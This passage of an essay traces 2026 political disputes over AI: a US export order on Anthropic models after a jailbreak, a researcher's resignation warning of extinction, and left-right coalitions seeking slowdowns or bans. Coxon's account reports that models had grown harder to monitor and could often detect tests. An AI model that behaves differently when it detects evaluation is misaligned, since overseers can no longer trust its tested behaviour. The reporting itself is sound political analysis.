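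Ben Thompson, who had predicted in February that the government would not tolerate a rival power, saw the June order as a continuation of the same conflict. In a passage quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos*, he concludes that Anthropic's leaders effectively want "power over everything and everyone". But Anthropic said in its statement about the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process. A company that wanted the final say over its own products would be unlikely to ask for such a law.

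The order divided Rationalists more than Hegseth's threats had. In February the government had been trying to remove limits on AI, but in June it was imposing one. Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't yet tell whether the result would be good or bad. He disliked that the government had singled out one company but welcomed proof that a government would dare to tell an AI company what to do. He also hoped the order might frighten investors away from funding ever-bigger models, and he asked people to stop assuming he was celebrating. Nate Soares thought the order showed that a ban on superintelligence could come just as suddenly. Liron Shapira, another campaigner against superintelligence, was glad of the precedent even though he thought the government had acted spitefully and stupidly.

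Mowshowitz mostly agreed with Yudkowsky but was more pessimistic. He thought an official who did not understand jailbreaks was unlikely to make anyone safer by giving orders to AI companies, since no usable model can resist every jailbreak. The controls also shut out the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had been helping to test Anthropic's safeguards. Some of Anthropic's critics said it had no right to complain because it had asked for regulation. Mowshowitz compared this to telling a man who had complained that his house was cold that he could not object when someone burned it down.

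On 26 June the government let more than 100 American agencies and companies use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the jailbreak. When the filter stops a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the company admitted that this would affect some ordinary programming work for a while. Sacks had said that a fix would end the matter, and it did after 18 days. But Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) calls the order the most significant government intrusion into an AI company's operations so far. The order came less than two weeks after Trump signed an executive order disclaiming any licensing system for AI.

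### Musk and the call for a slowdown

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in a public post that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had worked on the first and largest stage of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), an essay hostile to the Rationalists, notes that Musk called the affair a psy-op.

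That Saturday, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that companies had to improve their models more slowly. Altman agreed. Musk, who in February had accused Anthropic's staff of hating Western civilisation, wrote, "Dario is right", as Brewster (2026) reports in *'Dario is right'*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slowdown.

Musk's support is the best evidence of renewed agreement between the two sides, but he had not really changed his mind about the danger. He and the Rationalists had agreed about the risk of extinction for a decade, but about little else. His three-word post on X also committed him to nothing, and a slowdown would benefit his AI company, which was trying to catch up.

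Others on the Tech Right attacked Coxon himself. Pirate Wires, which Mike Solana founded, reported that a public relations firm with many AI safety clients had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he was not working with any outside organisation. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) reported that the firm had also booked interviews for Soares in advance to coincide with Coxon's announcement. The story relied on unnamed sources. If it is true, Coxon misled people about who was helping him, but his claim about AI developers could still be true. Two senior researchers still at Anthropic had confirmed much of what he said.

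### The "doomerism" memo

Later in September a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Scoop: Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. Its author, a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House, wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline", and that it put foreigners before citizens, shrimp before families and "possible machine minds" before Americans. The shrimp refer to effective altruists' work on animal welfare. The adviser listed Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who built the movement's network, and called their family and professional ties "The Anthropic knot".

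Anthropic had been trying to shed this association for some time. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism", and her brother Dario has denied being a member. The denials are a little strained, given Anthropic's early investors and her marriage to Holden Karnofsky. But the memo relies mostly on guilt by association. It lists abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds as reasons for conservatives to be alarmed, without showing that Dario Amodei supports any of them.

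The memo is also weak evidence about the Tech Right. According to Curi and Caputo, it reflects a gulf between Trump's followers and Silicon Valley's elite in general. They describe White House officials who see Anthropic's staff as liberals and "strange Californians", and one who advised against a meeting because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. These officials might also dislike Andreessen's e/acc friends. Effective altruists drew contempt from outside the right as well. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told the two reporters that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

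Trump himself wavered. The Associated Press reported on 14 September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. He did not say what those guardrails should be. Then on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

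Amodei made his own proposals at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wanted a law requiring the leading AI companies to assess risks, admit outside evaluators and submit to outside tests. The government could block dangerous training runs, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. Axios, in *AI leaders beg* (2026), reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", the charge he had made against Anthropic in October 2025.

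The charge had become easier to defend. In 2025 Anthropic's largest competitors had a record of opposing the rules it supported, but by the autumn of 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all endorsed a slowdown. A sceptic may reasonably suspect a cartel when the biggest companies in an industry agree to improve their products more slowly. But the waiting period would most disadvantage whichever company had the strongest model, and that was often Anthropic. A firm trying to protect its lead would probably not propose waiting two or three months while others caught up.

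### Rationalist distrust of Anthropic

Rationalists who defended Anthropic against Hegseth did not trust it unconditionally. Even in February, Alexander had wondered whether the company was playing down the danger of scheming AI to save money. In June, Mowshowitz would not vouch for its version of the jailbreak dispute, though he thought it would be strange for the company to lie when the truth was bound to come out. When Sacks said that Anthropic had put a product ahead of safety, Mowshowitz replied that it was obviously balancing the two, because a model would have to be useless to be perfectly safe.

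Coxon's criticism went further. He gave up shares two months before he would have owned them outright. In *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he told Axios that colleagues sometimes justified pushing ahead with "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China". He was also disturbed that models had become harder to monitor. They could often detect tests, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

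Evan Hubinger, the former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute who now leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10 percent. Fortune (2026) reported that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on course to get one. This weakens one of Alexander's reasons for liking the company, its safety research, because one of the people in charge of that research was not sure it would be finished in time.

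In an essay summarised in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to be able to slow or pause AI development. But it said it would not stop alone, because the least cautious developers would catch up. This is the fish-farm problem from Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch".

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer outside the Rationalist community, had similar worries. In an essay of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he urged safety-minded employees to quit. The usual objection is that if cautious people leave, the incautious will build the same machines with less supervision. Coxon's example gives Bengio some support. Coxon didn't have much public influence during his three years in the industry, but within a day of leaving he had more than any safety researcher still working there. However, his warning carried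 further because Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who had stayed, confirmed parts of it. If they had already left, Anthropic would have found it easier to dismiss him.

Yudkowsky wanted an international treaty to stop further escalation, which neither Coxon's colleagues nor Amodei had offered. He wrote in June that such a treaty "would be a definite good" and that anything short of one was "complicated". Amodei's November plan would still let Anthropic build stronger models, with more checks and delays.

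The people in these arguments often knew one another. Duncan describes a winter solstice ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, where nearly 500 people, including employees of organisations trying to build or contain AI, sang and listened to speeches. The organiser, Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong and put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50 percent, told them, "Guys… I don't think we're gonna make it." Duncan thinks such closeness is a reason to distrust the whole movement. It does make independent criticism harder, though it did not prevent Coxon's.

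### Bannon and the populist right

Some people worried about AI found new partners among Trump's populist supporters, above all Steve Bannon, who worked in the White House in Trump's first term and now hosts the podcast War Room. Their cooperation began before the Pentagon punished Anthropic. Bannon and AI safety groups both campaigned against a measure in Trump's budget bill meant to stop states from regulating AI, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That October Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck joined Bengio in signing a call for a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation with early support from Musk and Jaan Tallinn, coordinated the call, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Bannon, Tech Icons Join Call to Halt Superintelligent AI Development* (2025).

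In early January 2026, about 90 people from across the political spectrum met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans and kept the guest list secret. They produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which came out on 4 March, days after Hegseth's announcement, and calls for a ban on superintelligence and criminal penalties for AI companies. Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026) lists Bannon as a signatory, along with Susan Rice, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and the trade union federation AFL-CIO. The meeting took place weeks before the ultimatum to Anthropic, so it cannot have resulted from the break with the Tech Right.

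In January a White House correspondent told Steve Bannon's listeners that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention. Three of them had united against the fourth, the accelerationists around Andreessen, according to Perrotta's *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (2026). In May Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to have powerful AI models vetted before release, which put them at odds with the prevailing view in the White House (Axios, *Scoop: 60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, 2026). Opponents of Andreessen could therefore find allies inside Trump's movement.

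At least one person on LessWrong looked for allies among national conservatives. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference*, he told the audience how glad he was to be among people "who respect our ancestors, cherish our descendants, and love our nation", then argued that superintelligence would ruin everything. He used the three-day conference to learn which arguments worked on conservatives, nationalists and Christians. Joe Allen, of Bannon's podcast, interviewed him there and had also recently interviewed Soares.

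Opponents called this infiltration. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile account, claims that effective altruists founded the Humans First campaign and made Allen a co-founder to appeal to the right. It also reports that Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, had invited Allen to a private meeting in Manhattan and then to New Orleans. Outside money and organisation may well have helped, but Allen had spent years attacking transhumanism on Bannon's show and did not need to be persuaded to dislike superintelligence.

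Allen's views also show how narrow the partnership was. Many Rationalists are transhumanists, and Yudkowsky hoped for a friendly superintelligence long before he wanted a ban. A Blaze Media writer who interviewed Bannon in December 2025 cited "the atheist, polyamorous 'rationalists' of Silicon Valley" and the Vatican to show how different the groups worried about AI were. Rationalists shared very little with Bannon beyond a policy, whereas they had shared jokes, parties and a way of arguing with people on the Tech Right despite disagreeing with them about what to do.

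Yudkowsky and Bannon supported the policy for different main reasons. Bannon had warned for more than a year that AI would destroy jobs. His objection would become more urgent if a company proved that its next model was perfectly safe but would replace half of all office workers, even though that proof would remove Yudkowsky's strongest objection.

### Sanders and the left

On 15 September, Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, spoke about the dangers of AI at a Future of Life Institute conference in Washington (Digital Journal, *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment*, 2026). Coxon, who had resigned a week earlier, was due to join them (Curi, *Scoop: Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, 2026). More than two dozen members of Congress had responded to his warning by saying that something had to be done.

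A bill that such a coalition could support already existed. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator close to the populists, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would make developers submit their most advanced models for federal testing before release, which is close to what Bannon and his co-signatories asked for eight months later.

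Much of the left remained suspicious of the whole milieu. *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, examines the trust that will choose most of the company's board. One of the four trustees, Richard Fontaine, runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank with close ties to defense officials. The article treats his appointment as a sign that Anthropic, effective altruism and the security establishment are merging. One trustee is weak evidence of a merger, though Anthropic's long pursuit of military contracts better supports the claim that it has ties to the security establishment.

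Jacobin's complaint has little in common with Coxon's. A socialist could be satisfied if elected officials or workers controlled Anthropic, but Yudkowsky would object to superintelligence no matter who owned it. Critics on the left had also spent years dismissing talk of extinction as marketing, and they could still hold that view after a conference with Sanders.

### Votes and opinions after February

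No published survey or voting data shows whether Rationalists' politics changed after February 2026. The midterm elections took place on 3 November, but exit polls do not identify LessWrong readers, and donation records list donors' employers but not what they read. The public record for these months is what a few dozen writers, researchers and campaigners said and whom they appeared with. Most of them already had strong views about AI, so they are a poor guide to how an ordinary reader of Alexander's blog voted. Their public appearances do not show how they voted either, since someone who shared a stage with Bannon in September could have voted for Democrats in every race in November.
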